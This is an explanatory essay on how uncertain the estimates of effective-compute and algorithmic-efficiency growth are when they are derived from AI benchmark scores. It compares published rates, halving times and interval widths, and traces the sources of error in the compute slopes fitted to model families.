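# How uncertain are estimates of effective-compute growth based on AI benchmark scores?

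## What effective compute is and how benchmark scores are used to estimate its growth

Effective compute measures the resources behind an AI model, counting better methods as if they were more hardware. It is the model's training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train the model. The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen since some reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with $10^{25}$ FLOP, and matching it with the methods of 2024 would have taken $10^{26}$. The efficiency gain over those two years is 10, and the model's effective compute is $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024 terms.

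"Methods" here include new network architectures, better training procedures and better-chosen training data. Most of the literature calls the efficiency gain "algorithmic progress". In a 2026 essay for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho says he thinks that name is probably a misnomer, because much of the gain may come from data.

Forecasters want the yearly rate because it bears on how soon models reach a given capability and how soon smaller developers can copy it. It also matters for the question of whether AI research done by AI could speed itself up without extra hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated that scenario and found that learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. (Tadepalli's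 own "effective compute" is a different quantity, the compute available for running models rather than training them.)

### The efficiency part and the total

Effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, so a growth rate quoted for it may refer to the whole product or only to efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, so the annual growth factor for the whole product is about five times the factor for efficiency alone.

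Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, treated the two separately. They retrained a series of image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold. Their estimate of total growth runs only to 2018, when the efficiency gain was 25-fold. Multiplying that gain by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same calculation for language models between 2014 and 2023. They multiplied an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold by a roughly million-fold growth in training compute to get an increase of about 22-billion-fold.

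Yearly figures are easier to mix up, because some cover all of effective compute and others only part of it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 10× a year. This is the product of 1.5 for better chips per dollar, 2.5 for larger spending and 3 for algorithms, rounded down from 11.25. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is also 10× a year, but for efficiency alone. With training compute growing 5× a year, that implies a total of 50×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no total, but its figures of about 5× for training compute and 2–6× for efficiency multiply to 10–30×.

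### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

The efficiency part has a second ambiguity, because it can refer to either catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain on capabilities that nobody had reached before. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, draws this distinction most clearly. Researchers can observe catch-up progress using release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute, but frontier progress depends on a counterfactual. Hernandez and Brown, for example, imagine scaling up 2012 models with more compute, parameters and data, but no new ideas, until they match 2018 models. Nobody did this, and Scher points out that if somebody had, we would now be measuring catch-up progress instead.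 Researchers usually get around this problem by training one recipe at several sizes and extrapolating the trend.

Catch-up progress may well be faster than frontier progress. Once one model has reached a capability, other developers know it is possible and may be able to use that model as a teacher. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and doesn't count the larger one's training compute. Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute, an apparent thirty-fold efficiency gain. But distillation does little to help the developer with the largest compute budget surpass every existing teacher. On the other hand, better methods may be worth more at the frontier if returns to extra compute diminish steeply there, and Scher is unsure how steeply they diminish on practical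 tasks.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Efficiency gains shared by all developers came to 7.5× between the first part of that period and the last, or very roughly 3.5× a year. In the same data, the least training compute that a major developer used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. This second measure is bound to show faster progress because the model that used the least compute reflects both the shared gains and whatever its own developer does unusually well. Among the top scorers, training compute accounted for 77% of performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end.

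The word "frontier" needs a qualifier, because the models that set records for capability are mostly different from those that set records for reaching an existing capability with the least compute.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark doesn't stay useful long enough to measure either kind of progress over several years. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%, and at the current pace of improvement it may distinguish between frontier models for only a year or two.

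Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one capability index, with a method close to the one that testing researchers use to grade people who sat different exams. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $j$ a difficulty $D_j$ and a slope $\alpha_j$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,j)=\sigma\big(\alpha_j\,(C_m-D_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

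The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted score is 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. It levels off near 0% when capability is far below difficulty and near 100% when capability is far above it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises in between.

The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They exclude models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. A least-squares procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by bringing the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Two models with no benchmarks in common are still placed on the same scale, because other models' scores link their benchmarks.

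The scale is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does stretching the scale if the slopes shrink to match. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, a 2019 commonsense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65. Their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%, only ten percentage points apart despite a capability gap of more than one unit. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 3, the same two models would score 18% and 84%. The index needs benchmarks of many difficulties because a single benchmark separates some models much better than others.

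Ho and colleagues find a fairly steady rise of 0.55 units a year among models that set capability records. This trend does not follow from how they built the index, because the fit uses neither release dates nor training compute.

Epoch AI maintains a continually updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to its documentation. The ECI uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its values shift slightly whenever new scores are added, and only differences between models are meaningful. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared in September 2024. These 14 points and the 0.55 units above are on different scales, so a calculation can't mix them.

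### From the index to effective compute

Once the index has given each model a capability $C$, a second, separate equation relates that capability to the model's training compute $F$ with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$C = k\ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ is the compute slope, the amount the index rises for each unit increase in $\ln F$ when methods and data stay the same. The remainder, $b$, is method quality, the part of a model's capability that its training compute does not explain. Better methods raise $b$, which moves the whole line up and, by assumption, does not change $k$.

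Effective compute drops out of this equation. Let $E$ be the training compute that a developer would need to reach capability $C$ with the methods of the reference year, whose quality was $b_0$. Then $C = k\ln E + b_0$. Setting the two expressions for $C$ equal gives

$$\ln E=\ln F+\frac{b-b_0}{k},$$

so $E$ is training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain of $e^{(b-b_0)/k}$, as the definition requires. One can also write $\ln E=(C-b_0)/k$. Since $b_0$ is a constant, it disappears when we look at the change over a year:

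$$\Delta\ln E=\frac{\Delta C}{k},\qquad\text{and for the efficiency part alone}\qquad \frac{\Delta b}{k}=\frac{\Delta C}{k}-\Delta\ln F.$$

Given $k$, we can calculate the growth of total effective compute from the rise of the index, without knowing how much compute went into recent models. We need training compute only to isolate the efficiency part, by subtracting its growth from the total. Rescaling the index doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies $\Delta C$ and $k$ by the same factor.

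This approach treats a doubling of efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does the same and notes that this requires efficiency gains to be equally large at every scale of compute, which is open to doubt.

Ho and colleagues estimate $k=0.168$. With $\Delta C=0.55$, the yearly log growth of effective compute is $0.55/0.168=3.27$, so on this estimate total effective compute grows about $e^{3.27}\approx 26$× a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a figure of 4–5× a year for training compute. If we use 4.5× as an illustration, the remaining efficiency gain is $26/4.5$, or about 6× a year. Extra training compute then accounts for 0.25 of the index's yearly 0.55 increase, and better methods account for the other 0.30.

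The choice of 4.5× does not matter much. A newer summary from Epoch AI gives 5× a year with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, and over that interval the efficiency part falls from 6.6× to 4.4×. The slope $k$ matters more, because it divides the exponent. Lowering $k$ by 10% raises the total from 26× to 38× and the efficiency part from about 6× to more than 8×. This slope is an average over just three groups of models, whose individual slopes differ.

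Ho and colleagues also report about 6× a year, but by a different method. They compute $b$ for individual models with training compute estimates, leave out distilled models, and keep those that set capability records. Method quality in that group rose by $\Delta b=0.297$ a year, and $e^{0.297/0.168}$ is 5.9. The worked example above also implies a $\Delta b$ of 0.297, but agreement to the third decimal is partly luck. The example's 0.55 describes capability record-setters in the whole index, including models whose training compute outsiders cannot estimate, and its 4.5× is a round number from a different sample. The arithmetic is consistent, but the match should not count as independent confirmation of the 6×.

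### Three ways to estimate the rate

Researchers use three procedures, and Ho and colleagues try all of them on the same index.

The slope can be estimated from model families, such as Meta's LLaMA 2 models, whose members share methods and data but differ in size, so that a line through them shows the effect of compute alone. The 0.168 and the 6× come from this method. A pooled regression instead fits one equation to every model and estimates the separate effects of training compute and release date, which gave Ho and colleagues about 20× a year. Mertens and colleagues also run a pooled regression, on the scores of a single benchmark, with an added term for each major developer. The last procedure takes the models that reached a given band of capability with less training compute than any before them, and measures how steeply that record low falls over time. Ho and colleagues' median over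 ten such bands is about 10× a year.

The compute record has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of $k$. However, it measures catch-up progress by construction, and most bands contain a dozen models or fewer.

### Halving times and yearly factors

Many papers report how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed capability to halve. If this halving time is $h$ months, compute efficiency grows by a factor of $2^{12/h}$ per year. Conversely, a yearly growth factor of $g$ corresponds to a halving time of $h = 12/\log_2 g$ months.

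| Estimate | Halving time (months) | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 | 1.7× | 0.23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), language models | 8.4 | 2.7× | 0.43 |
| Scher, median over capability levels | 3.0 | 16× | 1.21 |
| Scher, weighted mean over capability levels | 2.1 | 57× | 1.76 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A one-month change in doubling time affects the yearly growth factor much more when the doubling time is short, which is easy to overlook when reading intervals. Shortening the doubling time from 14 months to 13 raises the yearly factor from 1.8× to 1.9×, while shortening it from three months to two raises the factor from 16× to 64×.

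For the same reason, yearly factors should be averaged on a logarithmic scale. Scher's main analysis has twelve capability levels with a measurable slope. For one of them, the compute required fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year, which dominates a direct average of the twelve yearly factors and brings it to 2,532×. Averaging their logarithms gives about 30×.

### Sampling, measurement and specification error

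An estimated rate can be off for three quite different reasons.

Sampling error arises because a dataset includes only models that were released and tested, and a different set of models would have given a somewhat different estimate. Standard errors and bootstraps (refitting the equation many times on random resamples of the data) measure this error, which shrinks as more models are added. The 8.4-month estimate in the table has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to growth of between 1.8× and 6.3× a year.

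Measurement error means that entries in the dataset are wrong. Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of closed models, and a benchmark score can depend on the prompt and on how long the evaluators let the model work. An early version of Scher's analysis produced rates such as 200× a year because Epoch AI's database listed the wrong compute for a couple of models, including Aya Expanse 8B. More data won't necessarily fix such errors. It can make the compute-record method less accurate, because that method uses the lowest compute figure at each level, and a figure that is too low by mistake becomes the record.

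Specification error comes from the choice of equation, variables and data for the fit, and it can be large. When Ho and colleagues (2024) pooled the ten equations that best predicted held-out data, the central halving time changed only from 8.4 months to 7.8, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The fast end of that interval rose from about 6× to 256× a year, even though the dataset was the same. In 2025, Ho and colleagues obtained estimates of 6×, 10× and 20× from a single index. These vary less, but for the same reason, although the 10× also differs because it is based on a falling compute record, which tracks catch-up progress.

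## The published ranges and what their intervals include

Central estimates of the compute efficiency gain run from about 2.5× to 60× a year, and the intervals around them span an even wider range. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho collected the estimates he could find and described error bars reaching from about 1.1× to 300× a year, though the figures in the table behind his chart run from 1.5× to 400×. He concludes only that efficiency improves severalfold each year, and he attributes most of the uncertainty to a shortage of good data.

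That survey also includes an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which derives the gain from the growing length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. The paper estimates a logarithmic rate of 1.265 a year (95% interval 0.667 to 3.614), equivalent to 3.5× a year (1.9× to 37×). Ho's table rounds this to 3× (2× to 40×).

Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's work up to September 2026, has no newer estimate of the rate than Ho's. Tadepalli published a newer one in October 2026, but it is a weighted average of four earlier results.

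| Estimate | Central, per year | Interval, per year | Coverage | Data period | Post-training counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), preprint | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× | 95% | 2012–2023 | No |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), conference version | 3.9× | 2.1× to 12× | 90% | 2012–2023 | No |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), headline | 6× | 2× to 50× | 95% | Up to 2025 | Partly |
| Scher (2025), calculated | 16× to 60× | None | n/a | 2023–2025 | Partly |
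| Scher (2025), personal view | 20× | 2× to 200× | 80% | n/a | Partly |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× | 95% | 2019–2025 | Partly |
| Ho for Epoch AI (2026), personal view | 10× | 2× to 50× | 80% | n/a | Yes |
| Tadepalli (2026), pooled | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 95% | 2012–2025 | Partly |

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the main training run on text, such as teaching it to follow instructions or to reason step by step. The 2024 study intentionally excludes it. "Partly" means that the scores include the effects of post-training because they come from finished models, while the compute figures mostly cover the main run because developers publish little about the rest. Ho intends his 10× figure to cover all training compute.

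### Calculated intervals and personal ones

Two rows of the table are statements of belief. Ho estimated 10× after reading the other estimates, several of which are lower, and warns that his figures might change from day to day. Scher, who also gives weight to the older literature, estimates 20×, which is near the lower end of the calculated range.

Ho's and Scher's intervals appear to have been chosen rather than calculated. Ho's runs from a fifth of his central estimate to five times it, and Scher's runs from a tenth to ten times. Calculated intervals are rarely so symmetric or use such round factors. The one from Whitfill and colleagues extends below its central estimate by a factor of 1.8 and above it by a factor of more than 10.

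A calculated 95% interval covers only sampling error and whatever else the procedure deliberately varies. It doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong or that developers have trained their models for the tests. A personal interval can account for all of this, and Ho lists several such concerns. But nobody can recompute a personal interval, and it is of little use to a reader who distrusts the author's judgment.

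### The 2024 study and its two versions

The most quoted estimate comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and its versions are easy to confuse.

The study measures how well a language model predicts text, rather than its test accuracy, using the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard text collections (two drawn from Wikipedia, plus the older Penn Treebank). Most of the results came from some 200 papers, and they ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. About 231 models had all the information they needed. They removed about 50 of these by keeping at most three models from any one paper, because near-duplicates would make the interval too narrow.

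Their equation starts from a known regularity, that loss $L$ falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$ and of the amount of training data $D$. They let both terms shrink over time as well:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y(Y-Y_0)}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y(Y-Y_0)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the publication date in years, $Y_0$ is a reference date, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the benefit of scale, and $\alpha_y$ and $\beta_y$ describe the benefit of being newer. A year of progress lowers the first term as much as multiplying $N$ by $e^{\alpha_y/\alpha}$ would, and similarly for the data term. Since training compute is roughly $6ND$, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency is the sum

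$$g=\frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha}+\frac{\beta_y}{\beta},$$

and the halving time is $\ln 2/g$ years. The scaling exponents sit in the denominators, as the compute slope $k$ did in the index method. If a resample of the data happens to give a very small exponent, the implied rate of progress shoots up. That is probably why the fast ends of these intervals are so extreme.

This is one of many equations that could fit the data. Better methods might reduce the number of parameters a model needs, the amount of data, or both. Each text collection might need its own constants or exponents, and the exponents might change over time. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 specifications, which combined 15 basic structures with different penalties on large coefficients. They compared the specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each one to all models except one, predicting the missing model's result,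 and repeating this for every model.

The comparison did not clearly favor one structure. The structure they prefer explains about 91% of the variation in held-out results, and the alternatives with different or changing exponents explain 88% to 91%. In the preprint, the preferred structure has a held-out error of 0.0486, against 0.0485 for the best alternative. They chose it because it has two fewer parameters and yields a single rate for all three text collections. These are sensible reasons of convenience, but an interval calculated from that structure alone leaves out the uncertainty about which structure is right.

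| Version and fit | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) | As yearly factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred structure | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Preprint, ten best structures | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| Conference, preferred structure | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Conference, across structures | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 (95% or 90%) | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |

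The abstracts of the preprint and the conference version both give a halving time of about eight months. The preprint's abstract gives an interval of 5 to 14 months, based on the preferred structure, while the conference version's gives 2 to 22 months, based on pooling the structures. Ho and colleagues call the wider interval a 90% interval in the abstract and a 95% interval in the body, so one label must be wrong. They also say there is reason to be sceptical of its fast end, which they report for transparency.

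The choice of central estimate matters more than the commonly quoted halving time of "eight months" suggests. Over nine years, a halving time of 7.5 months compounds to a gain of about 22,000×, the total that Ho and colleagues report. The conference version's preferred 6.1 months would compound to about 210,000×. Ho and colleagues are wary even of the smaller total, because no comparison within their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×.

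Computing the preprint's halving time numerically from the same equation, instead of using the formula, made almost no difference and gave 8.6 months with an interval of 4.5 to 14.5. Refitting the equation without the models that use the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, left about half the sample and made the estimate far less certain. The preprint's central estimate barely moved, to 8.8 months, but its 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute requirement rises over time, so the reduced sample could not establish that methods had improved.

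Parker Whitfill later found a bug in the study's code. According to Epoch AI, fixing it did not change the numbers much. Ho's survey gives the study's 95% interval as 1.5× to 64× and attributes the extra width to updated data. Converting the conference abstract's rounded range of 2 to 22 months to annual growth gives the same interval. The rounding makes a large difference at the fast end, where 1.7 months corresponds to 133× a year and 2 months to 64×.

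As a result, the same study is cited with very different amounts of uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6× a year, close to the preprint's narrow interval, which Tadepalli also uses. Ho's survey gives an upper end ten times higher. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts the eight-month doubling time to 2.83× a year and gives no interval. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of estimates from 3× to 60×. That range covers the central figures in three sources but not the uncertainty of each.

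### The intervals on one scale

Intervals with different coverage can't be compared directly. For the same state of knowledge, an 80% interval is much narrower than a 95% interval because it leaves out a fifth of the probability rather than a twentieth.

To compare the published intervals, we can measure each width in orders of magnitude, as $\log_{10}(g_{\text{high}}/g_{\text{low}})$, where $g_{\text{low}}$ and $g_{\text{high}}$ are the ends of the interval as yearly factors. If we assume that the yearly factor is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, then on the log scale an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to either side of the middle, a 90% interval 1.64, and a 95% interval 1.96. We can therefore convert all the widths to 90% coverage by multiplying 80% widths by 1.28 and 95% widths by 0.84.

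| Estimate | Width as published | Width at 90% coverage | Treatment of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), preprint, preferred | 0.55 | 0.46 | Fixed |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 0.70 | 0.58 | Average of four sources' widths |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), conference, preferred | 0.77 | 0.77 | Fixed |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 1.28 | 1.07 | Fixed |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), headline | 1.40 | 1.17 | Equation fixed, model family varies |
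| Ho and colleagues (2024), conference, across structures | 1.96 | 1.65 (1.96 if already 90%) | Varies |
| Ho for Epoch AI, personal | 1.40 | 1.79 | Judgment |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), preprint, ten best | 2.20 | 1.85 | Varies |
| Scher, personal | 2.00 | 2.57 | Judgment |

Fits with a fixed specification give intervals about half an order of magnitude to a little over one order of magnitude wide. Fits that let the specification vary give widths between 1.6 and 2 orders of magnitude, and the personal intervals are about as wide or wider. The preprint offers the cleanest comparison because the models and their scores stay the same. Going from one structure to ten there makes the interval four times as wide in orders of magnitude. A narrow interval in this literature is therefore mostly a result of using a single specification.

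Ho's personal interval and the 2025 headline interval both run from 2× to 50×, but Ho gives his as an 80% interval, which implies a spread about 1.5 times as large as the headline's after the adjustment.

The log-normal assumption is rough. It suits the personal intervals, which are symmetric on a log scale, better than the lopsided calculated ones. For the 2024 study, a log-normal halving time would be a more natural assumption. Redoing the adjustment that way changes the preprint's two widths from 0.46 and 1.85 to about 0.45 and 1.73, so the contrast remains.

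Tadepalli's interval is narrow because its width doesn't reflect how much its four sources disagree. Their central rates are 3.2×, 2.7×, 2.5× and 1.09× a year. The last comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and counts only improvements that are equally large at every scale of compute. Tadepalli averages the four logarithmic rates, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others, and then averages the widths of the four intervals in the same way. The 1.09× rate has no interval, so Tadepalli uses the preprint's interval for it. Elsewhere in the paper, Tadepalli does note that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

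Another method preserves the disagreement between sources. It treats each source's weight as the probability that it is right, picks a source with that probability, and draws a value from its interval. This widens the 95% range from 1.5×–7.5× to roughly 1.07×–12×. The change at the lower end is more serious, because 1.07× is close to no progress.

### Why overlapping intervals are weak confirmation

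Every interval in the first table contains the range from 2.1× to 6.3×, but this overlap doesn't prove that the true value lies in that range.

Intervals this wide would overlap even if the studies were independent, and these studies share data, benchmarks and authors. The studies by Scher, by Whitfill and colleagues, and by Ho and colleagues in 2025 all take training compute from Epoch AI's data, so an error in that data would affect all three. They also use many of the same public benchmarks, and training models for those tests would raise all three estimates. The Whitfill study and the 2025 Ho study both use Meta's Llama 3.1 models to estimate how much compute alone contributes. Ho is first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, wrote the 2026 survey, and has written with Whitfill on the same subject. The personal views and Tadepalli's pool partly summarize the other rows, so they add little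 new evidence.

A standard formula shows how much this can cost. If $n$ equally precise estimates have errors with correlation $\rho$ between each pair, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five estimates and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, that comes to about 1.7. Nobody has measured the actual correlation.

Ho thinks the agreement is still some evidence of fast growth, because different approaches all produce fast rates and he doubts that this is a coincidence. He also gives an example that needs no regression. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Comparing that improvement with the effect of compute among OpenAI's models without reasoning training implies a gain of about 2–5× a year. This is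 decent evidence against a rate near 1×, but much weaker evidence for choosing between 3× and 20×, because shared errors in compute or benchmarks could easily move an estimate by that much.

### Inference prices measure something else

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about 4× a year (a halving time of 6 months) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3× a year (7½ months) based on prices. The three figures appear to agree closely.

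The price-based figure comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running a model through a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) by the lowest available price per token. Their data cover April 2024 to late 2025, and the largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models. Among the models with the best combinations of score and price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. Part of that fall reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To remove those effects, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where they expect markups to be small, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3× a year.

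That 3× is an efficiency gain in using a model, whereas effective compute concerns the efficiency of training one. The two can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a smaller model for longer than would be optimal for training alone, using extra training compute to reduce the compute needed for each later use. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. Such a model appears as progress in the price data even though its training was less efficient. Reasoning models do the reverse. They reach higher scores for a given amount of training compute but write far more tokens, so Gundlach and colleagues record a higher cost.

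The average also covers large differences between score bands. Among all models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching a score fell by 31× a year in the highest band and by only 1.7× in the lowest. A different mix of bands could have put the overall figure well above or below 3×. Tadepalli asks how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Inference efficiency is the right quantity for that question and deserves the half weight it gets. For the growth of effective compute, however, the 3× figure does not confirm the 2.7× from the 2024 preprint, although the two are close.

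## Separating the effect of compute from the effect of time

Training compute grew as methods improved, so data on released models show their combined effect much better than the effect of either one. A lab training a new flagship model almost always uses more compute and better methods than it did for the last one. Ho and colleagues list this as a limitation of their 2024 study. They attribute 60–95% of the progress in language modeling to scale and 5–40% to methods.

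The numbers at the capability frontier show the problem. With the index rising by 0.55 a year and the logarithm of training compute by 1.5 (growth of 4.5×), the compute slope $k$ and the yearly rise in method quality $\Delta b$ have to satisfy

$$0.55 = 1.5\,k+\Delta b.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs of values satisfy it.

| Compute slope $k$ | Rise in method quality per year | Compute efficiency gain per year |
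|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.37 | 22× |
| 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 3.5× |
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.7× |
| 0.37 | 0 | 1× |

Every row fits the frontier trend equally well, including the last, in which methods do not improve. The efficiency gain varies so much because the slope $k$ divides an exponent, which also makes the errors lopsided. If the estimated gain is 6× a year, the true gain is more than 20× if the slope used is 0.05 too high, and just under 3× if it is 0.05 too low.

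To estimate $k$, researchers need models that differ in compute but not in methods.

### Slopes from three model families

Model families come close to this. In 2025, Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a line to each, with about four models per family, and averaged the slopes to get the slope of 0.168 used in their headline estimate of 6× a year. They then repeated the calculation with each family's own slope.

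| Family | $k$ | Rise in method quality per year | Gain per year, capability records | Gain per year, method-quality records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

The last column tracks the models with the highest method quality at release, meaning those that needed unusually little compute for what they could do. Its central estimate is about 9× with the average slope.

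A low slope raises the estimated growth in effective compute in two ways. It makes the divisor smaller, and it makes $\Delta b$ larger because any score gains that compute doesn't explain are attributed to method quality.

The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals, but they leave out the uncertainty in $k$, because Ho and colleagues calculated them from the scatter of method quality around its trend over time, holding each family's slope fixed. In the last column, the LLaMA 2 interval ends at 6× and the Llama 3.1 interval starts at 20×. Both describe the same models improving over the same period, so at least one interval must leave out most of its error.

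We can crudely include the uncertainty in $k$ by treating the three slopes as a random sample of the slopes that well-run families might have. Their average then has a standard error of about 0.024. Moving the average by one standard error changes the efficiency gain from 6× a year to about 4× or 10×. With only three slopes, a conventional 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.065 to 0.27, which corresponds to efficiency gains from 1.7× to around 1,000× a year. The upper figure is implausible, and three families from one company are hardly a random sample, but the calculation shows that three slopes establish little without other evidence.

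When Ho and colleagues keep distilled models in the dataset, they can add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15. The average slope falls slightly, to 0.1625, and they estimate a gain of around 5× a year. The same crude calculation with four slopes gives a narrower range, roughly 3× to 40×. The range narrows mostly because there is one more family, since the new slope lies well within the range of the other three.

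The estimate also depends on the averaging method. Averaging the slopes first gives 6×, while averaging the logarithms of the three yearly gains gives about 7×. Leaving out Llama 3.1 gives about 4×, so the headline estimate depends quite heavily on whether the Llama 3.1 slope is right.

### The low slope of Llama 3.1

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result than of the others, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. They could not explain the low slope, and to their knowledge Meta did not distill the smaller models.

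The low slope on their index also appears in Meta's own scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. To compare families at different score levels, we can convert each score $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns the index's S-shaped curve into a straight line. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports scores of 35.1% and 63.4% for the smallest and largest LLaMA models, and 45.3% and 68.9% for their LLaMA 2 counterparts. For each unit of log compute, log-odds rise by about 0.45 for LLaMA and 0.43 for LLaMA 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Llama 3.1 scores from 69.4% to 87.3% over a much wider range of compute, so log-odds rise by only 0.28 per unit. That is about two-thirds of the earlier values, much like the ratio between the slopes on the index. The comparison is flawed because the Llama 3.1 scores come from fine-tuned models and the others from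 base models. Correcting for lucky guesses widens the gap between the slopes.

Most of the flattening occurs between the two largest models in the family. The MMLU rise per unit of log compute is 0.37 between the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, not far below the older families, but 0.17 between 70 billion and 405 billion. The rise also falls on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 0.27 to 0.10. The largest model scored only 51.1% on GPQA, which suggests that the flattening is not just a result of running out of questions to get right.

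A likelier explanation is that Meta, according to its report, used the 405-billion-parameter flagship to improve the smaller models during post-training. This may not be distillation in the sense Ho and colleagues meant, but it similarly flattens the line through the family, because the smaller models gain some capability from compute spent on the flagship. If that is the main cause, $k=0.12$ is too low and 20× a year is too high.

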